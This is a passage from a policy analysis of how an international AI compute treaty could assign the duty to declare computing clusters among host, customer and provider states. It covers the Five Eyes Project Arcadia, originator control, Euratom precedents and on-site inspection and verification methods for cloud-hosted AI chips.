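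Some customers don't know where their machines are. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to control AI models after training, describes settings that restrict processing to a chosen region. Anthropic's setting offered "us" or "global". A foreign ministry that chose "global" might be unable to tell a treaty body which country its work ran in or give the machines' serial numbers.

The strict draft's schedule would cause more trouble, because parties update their registers every 90 days and C needs only about eight weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. British agencies could rent the cluster just after one update, finish a forbidden run and return it before the next, without Britain ever appearing in the register as the customer. To prevent this, parties would have to report every change of customer within days, which would be manageable for secret clouds but not for millions of commercial accounts.

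The biggest problem is that the government with the most to hide would be the only one reporting. If Britain declared only 300 of the 500 chips in C, nobody else would have a duty to correct the figure. Britain also could not open the Finnish building to inspectors without Finland's consent.

### The provider's home state declares

Cloud companies already have much of the information a register would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers record what hardware each customer orders and how many hours it is in use, and that customers would find these billing records very difficult or impossible to falsify. Data on power use and network traffic can help distinguish large training runs from other work. In an ordinary cloud, a provider can also close a customer's account.

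If the United States declared all the machines on its own soil and all those its companies operate abroad, it would cover about 76% of the world's computing power by Richardson and colleagues' rough estimate, or up to 80% for AI data centres. Washington could get most of this information from a handful of large companies that operate machines in many countries.

Public evidence also links chips to companies more easily than to places. Epoch AI traced most of the world's leading AI chips to their owners but located the facilities for only 15% of them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Epoch looked only for large facilities. Still, it suggests that the provider rule would make it harder to leave out machines owned by well-known companies.

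President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a precedent in American policy by calling for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Egan and Heim's proposal, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would also have providers report on a customer's staff and intended uses. A software company could probably accept this, but GCHQ could hardly let Amazon give the US government a list of GCHQ staff.

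An isolated cloud removes much of the provider's advantage. The company's headquarters may have no billing data on the workload and no way to switch it off. The United States can't send inspectors into a British building without British permission. It might know exactly how many chips the company delivered but almost nothing about what happened to them afterwards.

The provider rule also misses machines that no commercial provider owns or runs. If Britain bought the 2,000 chips in A and hired its own engineers to run them, there would be no provider whose home state could declare them. Many of the world's supercomputers are government projects, so this gap could be large.

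The political damage might be even greater. Washington would tell China and the other members about Britain's intelligence computers, while Britain itself declared nothing. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through providers could affect American companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. A British agency choosing a supplier would certainly notice if signing with an American company meant that Washington would declare the machines it used.

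In theory, the chip designer's home state could make the declarations instead. *Beyond Training* cites research by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes the nationality of the company selling the AI chips from that of the cloud provider. In the example, this rule would change nothing because Nvidia is also American. Worldwide, it would make the United States declare most AI chips, including many in China that no American company operates. Sales records are useful for checking a register, but Nvidia's having designed a chip doesn't give the United States access to the building that houses it.

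### One state declares and the others confirm

The host rule is the best of the three simple rules for a register of machines. Finland can find the chips, open the building and cut the power, and a chip can be in only one place at a time. The confirmation rule adds the facts that Finland lacks without counting any chip twice.

For C, Finland would declare 500 chips at an address. Britain would confirm that its government had the use of all 500, and the United States would confirm that the company had supplied them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists tracing chips through export documents as one method, and suggests that such methods, which detect violations but don't prevent them, could also help monitor AI agreements.

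The three figures would often disagree for innocent reasons. If chips failed at 9% a year, the high estimate given earlier, the company would replace 45 of C's 500 chips in the first year. Its records would show 545 chips delivered, while a Finnish official would find 500 in the racks. The strict draft counts a broken chip as a working one until the central body certifies that it has been destroyed, so Finland would have to list the other 45 or produce certificates for them. If it could do neither, the difference would be worth investigating.

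The table compares the rules using the six tests. For the confirmation rule, it assumes that the host makes the declaration.

| Test | Host | Customer | Provider's home state | Host, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts? | Place and number, if its laws require reports | Use; in a shared cloud, perhaps not place or number | Number supplied; use only partly | The three states together know most of them |
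| Can open the site? | Yes | Only at home | Only at home | Yes |
| Can stop the workload? | Yes, by cutting the power | Yes, immediately | Usually in an ordinary cloud, not quickly in an isolated one | Yes |
| Leaves gaps? | Clusters across borders; hosts outside the treaty | Idle chips and frequent changes of customer | Machines with no commercial provider | Few, if another state must step in |
| Counts machines twice? | No | Yes, if several customers share them | Yes, if two companies supply and run them | No, if only declarations count |
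| Exposes secrets? | Shows where the site is | Reveals the customer | Gives the home state a list of its allies' machines | Tells more governments than the other rules |

Confirmation protects secrecy least, because more people handle the information. It also creates work for states that would rather not be involved, and a state that failed to reply could hold up the register. The treaty therefore needs deadlines and a rule for what happens when a state misses them.

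### A model clause

A treaty could combine the host rule with confirmation in five short paragraphs:

1. Each Party shall declare every covered cluster on its territory, and its part of any covered cluster that crosses a border, whoever owns or uses the machines.
2. If another Party's government uses the cluster, or its provider's parent company has its headquarters in another Party, that Party shall confirm or correct the declaration within 30 days. It shall also tell the host about any covered cluster that the host has missed. Each Party shall allow companies to supply the necessary facts, whatever its secrecy laws provide.
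3. If the host is not a Party, or does not declare a cluster within 30 days of its installation, the Party whose government uses the cluster shall declare it. If there is no such Party, the Party where the provider's parent company has its headquarters shall do so.
4. If Parties disagree about whose territory a cluster is on, the Party that controls entry to the site shall declare it until they settle the matter. This does not affect any claim to the territory.
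5. Each chip shall count once, in the declaring Party's total. Declaring or confirming a cluster does not make a Party responsible for what another Party runs on it.

In the example, Britain declares A and the United States confirms it. Australia declares B and the United States confirms it. Finland declares C, and both Britain and the United States confirm it. That makes seven reports, the same number as when every connected state declares. But only the three declarations count towards the total, which is 3,150 instead of 6,800.

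The duty on customers in paragraph 2 applies only to governments. If every bank or university that rented a few chips had to confirm a declaration, the register would be unworkable because of the paperwork. A government might try to avoid the duty by renting through a contractor, so the treaty should count use on a government's behalf as use by that government. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can identify who really owns or controls a customer. Systems that several allies share need more detailed rules.

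The sentence about secrecy laws is essential. Without it, Britain could make it a crime for the company's British staff to tell their American headquarters how many chips were in A, and the United States would have nothing to confirm. The United States would also need a domestic law requiring the company to report, because the CLOUD Act does not require it to.

Paragraph 3 prevents the total from falling to zero. If Finland left the treaty, Britain would have to declare C. If Finland stayed in but missed the deadline, Britain would declare the cluster and Finland would still have broken the treaty. Britain's declaration would be weaker, because Britain has no power to open the Finnish building to inspectors. Members could solve this by agreeing not to use machines in a non-member country unless its government had promised to admit inspectors.

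The tie-break in paragraph 4 is for disputed land, where two governments might both claim a data centre or both disown it. It selects the government that can actually let inspectors in. Foreign military bases are a different problem. An American base in Britain is clearly on British soil, but British officials may not know what is inside. The host could ask the visiting force for the figures, as under the chemical weapons rules.

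Negotiators might prefer to make the customer state the default declarer for clusters that only one government uses. The result would be the same for A and B, but for C, Britain would declare and Finland would confirm. This would measure British capacity more accurately. However, the treaty would have to define exclusive use, and a cluster's status could change whenever the agency let someone else use a few racks. It seems simpler to let Finland and Britain swap roles by agreement, provided they tell the treaty body first and Finland still lets the inspectors in.

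The clause covers machines and does not replace a separate duty to report training runs in advance. Cluster A could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, while Washington has 30 days to confirm the declaration. A shorter deadline would help a little, but even a perfect register would show only who has the means to break the treaty.

### Would it reveal which company serves which spies?

If the United States confirmed the declaration of A, anyone who read both documents would know that an American company supplied a British government cluster. That would matter more to Britain, which has never officially named its supplier, than to Australia, which has named its own.

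The confirmations could leave out the agency's name. Britain would need to say only that its government used C, not whether the user was GCHQ or the weather service. Leaving out the name would protect very little if the cluster was at a guarded site with no other plausible user.

Confirming only national totals would reveal less, because the American report would not connect any particular company with a particular site. The United States could report the total number of accelerators American companies had installed in Britain, and the treaty's staff could compare this with everything Britain had declared from American providers. But a small error in a large total can hide a whole cluster. If American companies had installed 200,000 chips in Britain and the staff ignored differences of up to 1%, they might not investigate even if all 2,000 chips in A were missing.

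For that reason, the treaty's staff should receive the figures for each site and keep them confidential, while other governments see only totals. The staff would have to be trustworthy, and members would have to accept that they could not examine everything themselves. Under the strict draft, however, the central body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Britain would want a firm assurance that the register of machines worked differently.

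Revealing the location would probably do more damage than revealing the supplier. Even Australia keeps the addresses secret. Any useful register would have to include the addresses, whichever state provided them, because inspectors can't count chips in a building unless they know where it is.

A treaty can at least avoid exposing sites that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart note that a duty to declare every data centre above, for example, 5 megawatts might cover buildings that run a government's classified networks. This is another reason they prefer tracking chips, which is also more likely to cover A. Koopmanschap and Barten use a ratio of 10,000 H100s to 10 megawatts. At that ratio, A's chips need only about 2 megawatts, so a 5-megawatt threshold would miss A unless the building also held a lot of other equipment.

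Britain's confirmation would probably reveal to Finland that a British agency was using machines on Finnish soil, if Finland didn't already know. GCHQ might object, but a host government has a good claim to know that much. GCHQ could avoid the problem by keeping its machines in Britain, as it reportedly does now.

### Would rivals trust allies to confirm each other?

Every state that declares or confirms A and B belongs to the Five Eyes. Finland does not, but it is in NATO with Britain and the United States. If these three states agreed to report 300 chips in C instead of 500, their figures would match, but the match would give China no reason to be reassured.

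Confirmation is useful mainly when the allies are not all lying together. It would catch clerical errors, a company that underreported its chips to the host, or a British agency that hid machines from Finland. It would also make a conspiracy harder to keep secret, because officials in several countries and company employees would have to keep to the same false figures for years.

The false figures would also have to match records that start long before a chip reaches the cloud. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip makers register their factories and report how many chips they make and where they send them. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase records from the large cloud companies. To hide 200 chips in C, the allies would have to explain why the records showed 200 chips leaving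 a factory but not arriving anywhere.

To Beijing, most of the factories are no more neutral than the confirming states. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and South Korean and American companies make the specialised memory. China would want its own inspectors to examine the factory records, and the United States would want its own inspectors to do the same for chips made in China.

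China would also have sources that don't depend on any ally's paperwork. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The first three need access to the machines and more technical development. China could use its own intelligence agencies immediately, and it surely would.

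The example's clusters are small for these methods. Baker and colleagues designed them for uses that run thousands of chips for several months, a scale that A barely reaches and B and C do not. Satellites may fail to identify data centres below about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. China would therefore have to rely most on the allies' figures for the clusters it was least able to find itself.

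The United States would have the same worry about China's partners. Richardson and colleagues' data include eight countries where Chinese companies accounted for all the investment with an identified American or Chinese operator, and 26 where American companies did. Under the model clause, China would have to confirm the clusters its companies ran in the first group, and the United States would be no more inclined to believe China than China would be to believe the United States. Both sides would therefore have a reason to accept the same checks, though the United States would have more clusters to confirm.

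The lower the treaty's limit, the more trust the clause requires. If the ban began at 10²⁵ FLOP, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, C would need about 19 months of uninterrupted training to break it, and A about five. China might tolerate some doubt about 500 chips under those terms. If the ban began at 10²⁴, China would have only eight weeks to discover that the allies had misled it about C, and could reasonably demand much better evidence than their signatures.

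## Who declares a system that several allies share?

The model clause works best when each cluster serves only one government. The Five Eyes countries are building a system that all five armed forces will use at once, so a treaty would also have to cover computing that belongs to a group of states.

### Project Arcadia

The system is called Project Arcadia. *OIA 2026 5861 Project Arcadia* (2026), a set of briefings the New Zealand Defence Force released under the country's freedom of information law, describes it as the next "digital information sharing environment" for the five countries. It will be cloud-based and replace an older shared system, whose name the Defence Force blacked out.

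Arcadia is a military project, separate from the British and Australian intelligence clouds. New Zealand's two main intelligence agencies told a newspaper that it was a matter for the Defence Force, according to the Otago Daily Times' *DoW AI war project info ‘delusional’*. But the briefings list intelligence among the communities that will use Arcadia, so the separation isn't complete. The intelligence clouds may also raise the same problem. Andrew Shearer said that Australia's was designed from the start to work with those of the United States and Britain (Breaking Defense, 2023).

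The Pentagon promoted Arcadia in May 2026, after the five countries' defence technology chiefs held a summit in Washington. According to the US Department of War's *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026), the five had made a "binding commitment" to use it for AI and for the data that commanders need to direct their forces. The aim is a common operating picture, a shared, constantly updated view of the battlefield. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called Arcadia "the digital backbone of our coalition" in the department's *Partner Nations Hammer Out Foundation for Digital Transformation at Leadership Summit*.

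The New Zealand briefings describe Arcadia as a real programme with a budget and a joint office. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst in New Zealand, told the Otago Daily Times that it was the latest reinvention of interoperability with AI added, and that the summit was "nothing of significance". He may be right about the press release, but he seems to understate the programme.

They also describe a memorandum of understanding under which the five countries will jointly pay for, develop and maintain the system. The memorandum sets up several levels of governance and a Cooperative Program Office, which can deliver some capabilities centrally. The Defence Force blacked out its duration and cost ceiling. In October 2026 the public broadcaster RNZ reported that the partners appeared to have signed the memorandum in May, but the Defence Force had not confirmed the date.

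The Pentagon's word "binding" may overstate the legal position. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand usually treat a memorandum of understanding as a political commitment, while the United States often treats one as a legal agreement. The chief or vice chief of the New Zealand Defence Force signs its military-to-military agreements, which produce no Cabinet papers, according to the force's *OIA 2025 5575 US National Defense Authorisation Act* (2025). Allies could use such a document to divide work and costs, but not to determine which of them owed China a declaration.

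New Zealand expects the build to take six years, according to iTnews' *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia*. According to an April 2026 briefing, the spread of costs was not yet known and an American programme office was working on it. The briefing put New Zealand's capital spending on its national part at NZ$3.3 million, or about US$1.9 million at an assumed exchange rate of US$0.58. About a third of that would buy 16 H100s at US$40,000 each, the strict draft's threshold for registering a cluster, but the briefing doesn't show that any of the money was spent on AI chips.

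In the same briefing, officials warned that without the memorandum New Zealand would be "effectively cut off" from future information exchange among the five and would risk becoming a "lower trust, lower influence partner". They were trying to persuade their superiors to join, so they had reason to put it strongly. But if a government believes the warning, it will be reluctant to tell a treaty body anything its larger allies want to keep secret.

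The government has been more reassuring in public. The office of the defence minister, Chris Penk, told RNZ that "each nation's sovereign requirements are maintained". *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026), RNZ's report in the Otago Daily Times, added that the government would still have to seek Cabinet approval for the funding. The assurance does not specify what those requirements are. They probably include control over a country's own data, but a country could have complete control of its data and still not know which machines processed it.

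No cloud company appears in the parts of the briefings that the Defence Force left uncensored, and the Defence Force has refused for security reasons to discuss which tools it will use. AWS has contracts with British and Australian intelligence, but they don't show that it supplies Arcadia. The five planned to hold their next summit in Sydney in November 2026, which might have revealed more, but no public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December.

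### One workload, several states

Arcadia's hardware may be fairly easy to declare. The New Zealand briefings describe Arcadia as a "federated" system, in which each country keeps its own platforms and connects them to the others through common standards. New Zealand plans to have its own computing and AI tools at several levels of classification, under the Defence Force's control. If the host state declares machines, New Zealand would declare those in New Zealand and Australia those in Australia. Any machines the joint office provides would also be in some country, and that country could declare them even if all five had paid for them.

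It is harder to tell which state should declare a workload. Suppose a British officer asks Arcadia to identify the ships near a convoy. The radar data comes from a Canadian frigate, the machines are in Australia and the model comes from an American company. Britain asked the question, Canada allowed the use of its data, Australia could cut the power, and the joint office may have chosen the model. The customer state is defined as the one that decides what runs on the machines, and it is hard to say which of them decided that here.

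The officer might not know where the calculation happened either. New Zealand's design includes an "AI broker", software that passes each request to a suitable AI service, and an exchange through which platforms offer these services to one another. The briefings don't show whether requests will cross borders this way. If they do, the country where the calculation happens could change from one minute to the next.

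This matters little for a single question, because most of the proposed treaties limit training, but allies can also train models together. Adapting a model to one agency's documents, as in the earlier example, takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which needs no approval under the strict draft. If each of the five allies contributed that much text to a shared run, it would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the approval threshold. If each counted only its own share, none would have to report the run.

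A larger run could exceed the ban in the same way. Suppose each ally contributes 200 H100s and they train one model together for 30 days at 40% of the rated speed:

5 × 200 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just over the strict draft's limit, but each country's share is only about 2 × 10²³. The allies wouldn't even have to exchange their secrets, because in federated learning each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model's parameters. This would appeal to armed forces that want a common model but don't want to hand over their files. A treaty therefore has to count a joint run as a whole, wherever its parts take place.

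Under the nuclear wording on sponsored research, each of the five allies that had "funded" the run through the memorandum would have to declare it, so they could not all stay silent. But New Zealand might have paid a small part of the cost and know only what the joint office had told it. Naming one lead state before the run starts would be more practical. The lead state would declare the total FLOP, the sites and the purpose, and the others would confirm their parts under the same reference number. If the allies did not name a lead state, each would have to make the full declaration.

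Arcadia's records could show which ally had started a run. *From planning to action* (2026), by Canada's Department of National Defence, reports that Canada and the United States signed an arrangement in November 2025 to accept each other's digital credentials on their defence networks. A shared system that checks every user's credentials can also log the user's country. The log would be less informative if the joint office's staff started the runs on everyone's behalf.

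### Originator control

Even an ally that knows all the facts may not be free to report them. Under originator control, a state that receives intelligence may pass it on only with the consent of the state that supplied it. The practice is as old as the Five Eyes. The partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, which barred each country from revealing even the agreement's existence to a third party without the other's consent.

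New Zealand's armed forces follow similar rules when they use allied computers. The New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2026 5704 Interactions with partners* (2026) explains that when its staff create or keep information on a partner's system, an international agreement specific to that activity applies. The Defence Force's lawyers add national conditions, or caveats, on how others may use the information. The caveats are secret, so a treaty inspector could not learn from public sources what New Zealand had allowed.

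A shared system needs a record of where each piece of data came from to apply such conditions automatically. At a conference in 2024, Brigadier General Eric Vandenberg of Canada's defence department described a future shared cloud in which tags on the data would identify who and where it came from, according to a Breaking Defense report excerpted by the blog Mesazona (2024). Such tags could stop a Canadian file from reaching the wrong reader, but they are less useful once a model has been trained on thousands of files with different conditions.

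Suppose the United States supplies Arcadia machines for a site in Australia, and a British-led team uses them to train a model on data from all five allies. The table shows what Australia might need before it could tell a treaty body about the training run.

| Fact | Who probably knows it | Consent Australia might need |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the site | Australia | None |
| Number and type of chips | The United States; Australia, if it counts them | American, if Australia knows the figures only from a classified American document |
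| Who ordered the run | Britain and the joint office | British |
| Training data | Each ally, for its own part | All five, including Australia's own |
| The finished model | The allies that use it | Probably that of every ally whose data went into it |

Australia could avoid most of the problem with the hardware by sending its own officials to count the chips, because the information would not have come from an ally. The Americans might still object that the whole installation was classified.

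The training data is a bigger problem, because the strict draft requires a state to submit it before a training run as large as the pooled one. Any of the five allies could therefore refuse consent and prevent the others from making a complete declaration.

Originator control is a strong custom among intelligence services, but a national court can override it. In 2008 British judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs about American treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary objected that the information came from the United States, which might share less in future. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, largely because an American court had already made the main facts public. In 2013 Parliament limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

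A host that declared an ally's secrets without permission would therefore be more likely to lose access to intelligence than to be sued. Britain would probably survive a quarrel with Washington over seven paragraphs. New Zealand has much less room to anger its allies, since its own officers expected to be cut off if it merely stayed out of Arcadia.

The model clause already tells each party to let companies supply facts despite its secrecy laws. It needs a further sentence for secrets that belong to other governments:

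*Each Party consents in advance to the release to the treaty body, by any other Party, of the location, number and type of the chips in a shared system, and of the size and purpose of any declared training run on it. No Party shall take part in a joint run unless every participant has agreed to release the other facts the treaty requires.*

Under the second part, a refusal of consent is a reason not to train. Otherwise, allies could use one another's secrecy as an excuse for a training run that none of them had declared. Allies have to consent in advance because the strict draft gives inspectors access to a site within 24 hours, and officials in five capitals could easily take longer to agree on a reply.

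This clause would not bind an ally outside the treaty. If the United States stayed out and Australia joined, Australia would have to get the same consent in Arcadia's own memorandum before it accepted more machines. If Washington refused, Australia could keep the machines out or break one of its promises.

### Euratom and a joint declaration

The allies could instead make one declaration for the whole group. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows something similar for safeguards agreements, which states may conclude "either individually or together with other States". The main example is INFCIRC/193, an agreement that took effect in 1977 between the IAEA, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons.

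Under Euratom's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, nuclear plants send their accounts of nuclear material to the European Commission, which acts for Euratom. The Commission checks them, keeps central records and reports to the IAEA. The reports list the material in each accounting area separately, so the IAEA doesn't have to rely on a single total for Europe. Each member state is also a party to the agreement.

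The Soviet Union had objected to this idea during the treaty negotiations in the 1960s. West Germany was a member of Euratom, and Soviet diplomats complained that letting Euratom check its own members would amount to "self-inspection". The compromise agreement kept Euratom's system and gave the IAEA the right to verify its findings, including through the IAEA's own measurements. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty only in 1975, after signing that agreement.

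China would make the same complaint about the Five Eyes, with better reason. Euratom has legal personality, its own inspectors and direct power over companies. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months for breaking safeguards rules. The Five Eyes have no comparable body. The New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2026 5767 Five Eyes 08 05 2026* (2026) says the force uses the name for a group of countries that cooperate closely, and that this use doesn't come from any new agreement among the five. Arcadia's joint office could compile a declaration, but no public document suggests it could punish an ally for a false one.

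Argentina and Brazil address the problem of self-inspection differently. In 1991 the two countries, long-standing rivals that had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint agency for nuclear accounting. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the IAEA also carries out its own checks. Each country has an interest in catching the other cheating, which makes their findings more believable than those from mutual checks among five countries that share intelligence and fight alongside one another.

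Euratom is also a poor precedent for military machines. Its founding treaty exempts nuclear material that is being specially processed for defence or is already in a military establishment. Arcadia would be entirely military, so allies that copied Euratom's reporting rules and exemptions would not have to report it.

A joint declaration would still have advantages. The five could settle questions of consent among themselves before reporting, and they would count each shared machine exactly once. Outsiders would also learn less about which ally was doing what. That would benefit GCHQ but would be a serious defect for China, especially if the treaty limited each country's computing. If the five reported 10,000 chips as a group, one of them could be using 9,000 in a month despite its own limit of 3,000.

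Euratom's later rules suggest a better division of the work. Under the Additional Protocol for its members without nuclear weapons, the Commission reports on nuclear material, while each state declares the research it sponsors. Arcadia's joint office could likewise prepare the site-by-site register of shared machines, and each host state would sign for the machines on its territory. The lead state would declare each joint training run in its own name. This would save the allies some paperwork and give China a particular government to blame for each false entry, even where several states were responsible for the same breach.

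Each ally would also need to keep records good enough to make its own declaration if it left the group. When Britain left Euratom at the end of January 2020, it had until the end of that year to get its own nuclear accounting system running. The Commission had done most of this work for decades, so Britain needed new staff, new software and a new agreement with the IAEA. A country that left Arcadia would have a harder time if the only record of what its forces had run was on a system it could no longer access.

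## Could a declaration be checked, and who could block the check?

Suppose China suspects that British agencies are training a forbidden model on cluster A, the hypothetical cluster of 2,000 H100s in Britain run by an American company, and asks the treaty body to inspect it. Some of the files on the cluster came from American and Australian intelligence. The inspectors would need consent or help from GCHQ, the British government, the company, the United States and the allies whose files are there. Only the British government could keep the inspectors out of the building, but the others could leave them with very little to see.

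### From the request to the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for a visit like this, described in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site on another member's territory. If an AI treaty copied these rules, China would have to identify the site and explain what it suspected. No inspector could be Chinese or British. China could send an observer, who would see only what Britain allowed. Negotiators might want to keep Americans off the team too, since an American company runs the machines.

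Britain would get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team landed. If it had already declared cluster A, it would have 24 hours to bring the team to the site and up to three more for a briefing. At an undeclared site, the two sides could argue for days about where the perimeter was, and Britain would have 108 hours from the landing to let the team in. The inspection could then last 84 hours, or longer if Britain agreed.

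No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how a government would behave if inspectors arrived at an intelligence site.

GCHQ would want to hide whose communications it collects and what it searches for. It is part of the British state, so it has no right of its own under international law to refuse a check, but ministers would still listen to it closely.

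The British government would need a domestic law to get inspectors into a private company's building. For chemical inspections, the energy department, DESNZ, has powers under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Australia has a similar statute, with sections on warrants and managed access and an offence of interfering with monitoring equipment (Australian Government, 2014). Britain's main ground for limiting an inspection would be national security, to the extent the treaty allowed it. If the cluster were in Finland, Finland would also have to agree to the inspection, as the countries that hosted missiles did.

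The company would want to protect the design of its servers and its reputation for keeping customers' secrets. It could cite its property rights and the confidentiality terms of its contract, but a British warrant could override both. The inspectors would still need the company's engineers to tell them which racks hold accelerators and how they are connected. Those engineers could refuse if answering would be a crime under the Official Secrets Act.

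The US government has no say over who enters a British building, but its export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when this happens abroad. BIS's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a US Commerce Department rule, makes an exception for nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. An AI treaty would need its own exception. Counting sealed servers would reveal little, but the company might reasonably refuse to open one or explain its firmware until the US government had changed the rule.

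Allies whose files are stored on the machines also have no legal power to keep inspectors out. They would rely on originator control and on threatening to share less intelligence in future. Their objection would be much weaker if the inspectors could examine the machines without seeing any files.

### What Britain could cover up

Chemical weapons inspectors handle this problem through managed access. The inspected state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Its staff may put papers away, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit how many rooms or buildings the inspectors can choose to enter, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. They may also limit a chemical test to whether a banned substance is present, so that the inspectors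 don't learn what else is in the sample.

In exchange, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use managed access to hide a violation, and the inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received.

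An AI treaty couldn't copy this list unchanged, because the list allows the state to cover computers and log them off. Computers are usually incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but in cluster A they are what the inspectors came to see. If British officials covered the racks and logged everyone off, the inspectors could do little more than count the racks.

The limited chemical test is a better model. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that could run agreed tests on a state's AI models, data and code and release only a tiny amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail". GCHQ could check beforehand that the computers would release nothing else.

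Random selection would also work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Suppose cluster A has 250 servers with eight chips each, and inspectors open 25 servers at random. If GCHQ had tampered with 50 servers, the inspectors would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one. If it had tampered with only five, the chance would fall to 41%, but the 40 chips in those servers would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, the proposal would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and cluster A is small by commercial standards.

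The convention's exit rules would be a serious weakness. Inspectors may check lorries leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even at a declared site, an engineer could copy the model and erase the training records well before the inspectors arrived. The treaty body would therefore need records made before the visit that GCHQ could not alter.

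If Britain refused to cooperate, the treaty could count the refusal as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could also presume that Britain was hiding something worse, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. Scher and colleagues would let a country continue using its AI chips only while supervision can verify that the use is safe, so under their rule Britain could keep its secrets by switching the cluster off.

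### Six ways to check the machines

In the study of six layers of verification mentioned earlier, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared machines do anything else? Are there other machines that nobody declared? A government can cheat by getting past the checks on only one of these, so the weakest set of checks determines how good the system is.

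Both the owners and the users of large clusters would have to make declarations. For cluster A, the company might declare the chips and GCHQ the workloads. GCHQ's declaration would include the model, the training data and the code, and would go into secure computers of the kind described above, not to a foreign official.

The table gives the study's view of how ready each layer is. The third column applies the layers to cluster A.

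| Layer | What it does | Whose cooperation it needs | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Chip designer, company and GCHQ | Some versions are common, but security is too weak; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Company and GCHQ, including encryption keys if the data is encrypted | Some could be added to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
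| Power meters and other sensors | Devices estimate how much work the chips did | Company and GCHQ | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Company, and Britain to protect the staff | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Company, GCHQ and Britain | Simple and well precedented; effectiveness unclear |
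| National intelligence | Rivals spy on the site | Nobody's | Well precedented; effectiveness unclear |

Five of the six layers therefore need the company's help, but that help would not be enough for any of them. China would also worry about who built the devices. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the designs, scan the finished devices and take some of them apart. They conclude that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers.

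The layers that rely on staff are available now, but they work poorly for a secret cloud. They depend on large groups finding it hard to keep quiet, and the study counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. GCHQ could use a small, vetted team whose members could all go to prison for talking. AI can also do more and more of the engineering, so a forbidden run needs fewer people than it did in 2025.

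Sensors have a different weakness, which is measurement error. If the power readings were accurate only to within 10%, 200 of cluster A's chips could do undeclared work undetected and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months. The same error would matter much less with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, because those chips would need four years to reach it.

GCHQ would object that even power readings reveal when it is busy, but governments have exchanged more sensitive measurements. Scher and colleagues note that under START I, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back.

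Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that might suit a secret cloud better. Inspectors would make sure that each group of, for example, 128 chips had only a slow connection to the others. The groups could still run finished models, because text needs little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently train one model together. A single group would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with two weeks for the whole cluster. Nobody would have to read GCHQ's code, but GCHQ could no longer do large training runs that the treaty allowed.

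To decide whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation, Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring the provider to report violations, so that its silence would indicate complicity. This makes sense for an ordinary cloud, but in cluster A the provider's headquarters might be silent because it couldn't see the workload, and its cleared staff might be silent because British law forbade them to speak.

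### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a network tap at the edge of a whole data centre. The tap relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the code, but nobody can realistically recover the data from the code or find different data that gives the same code.

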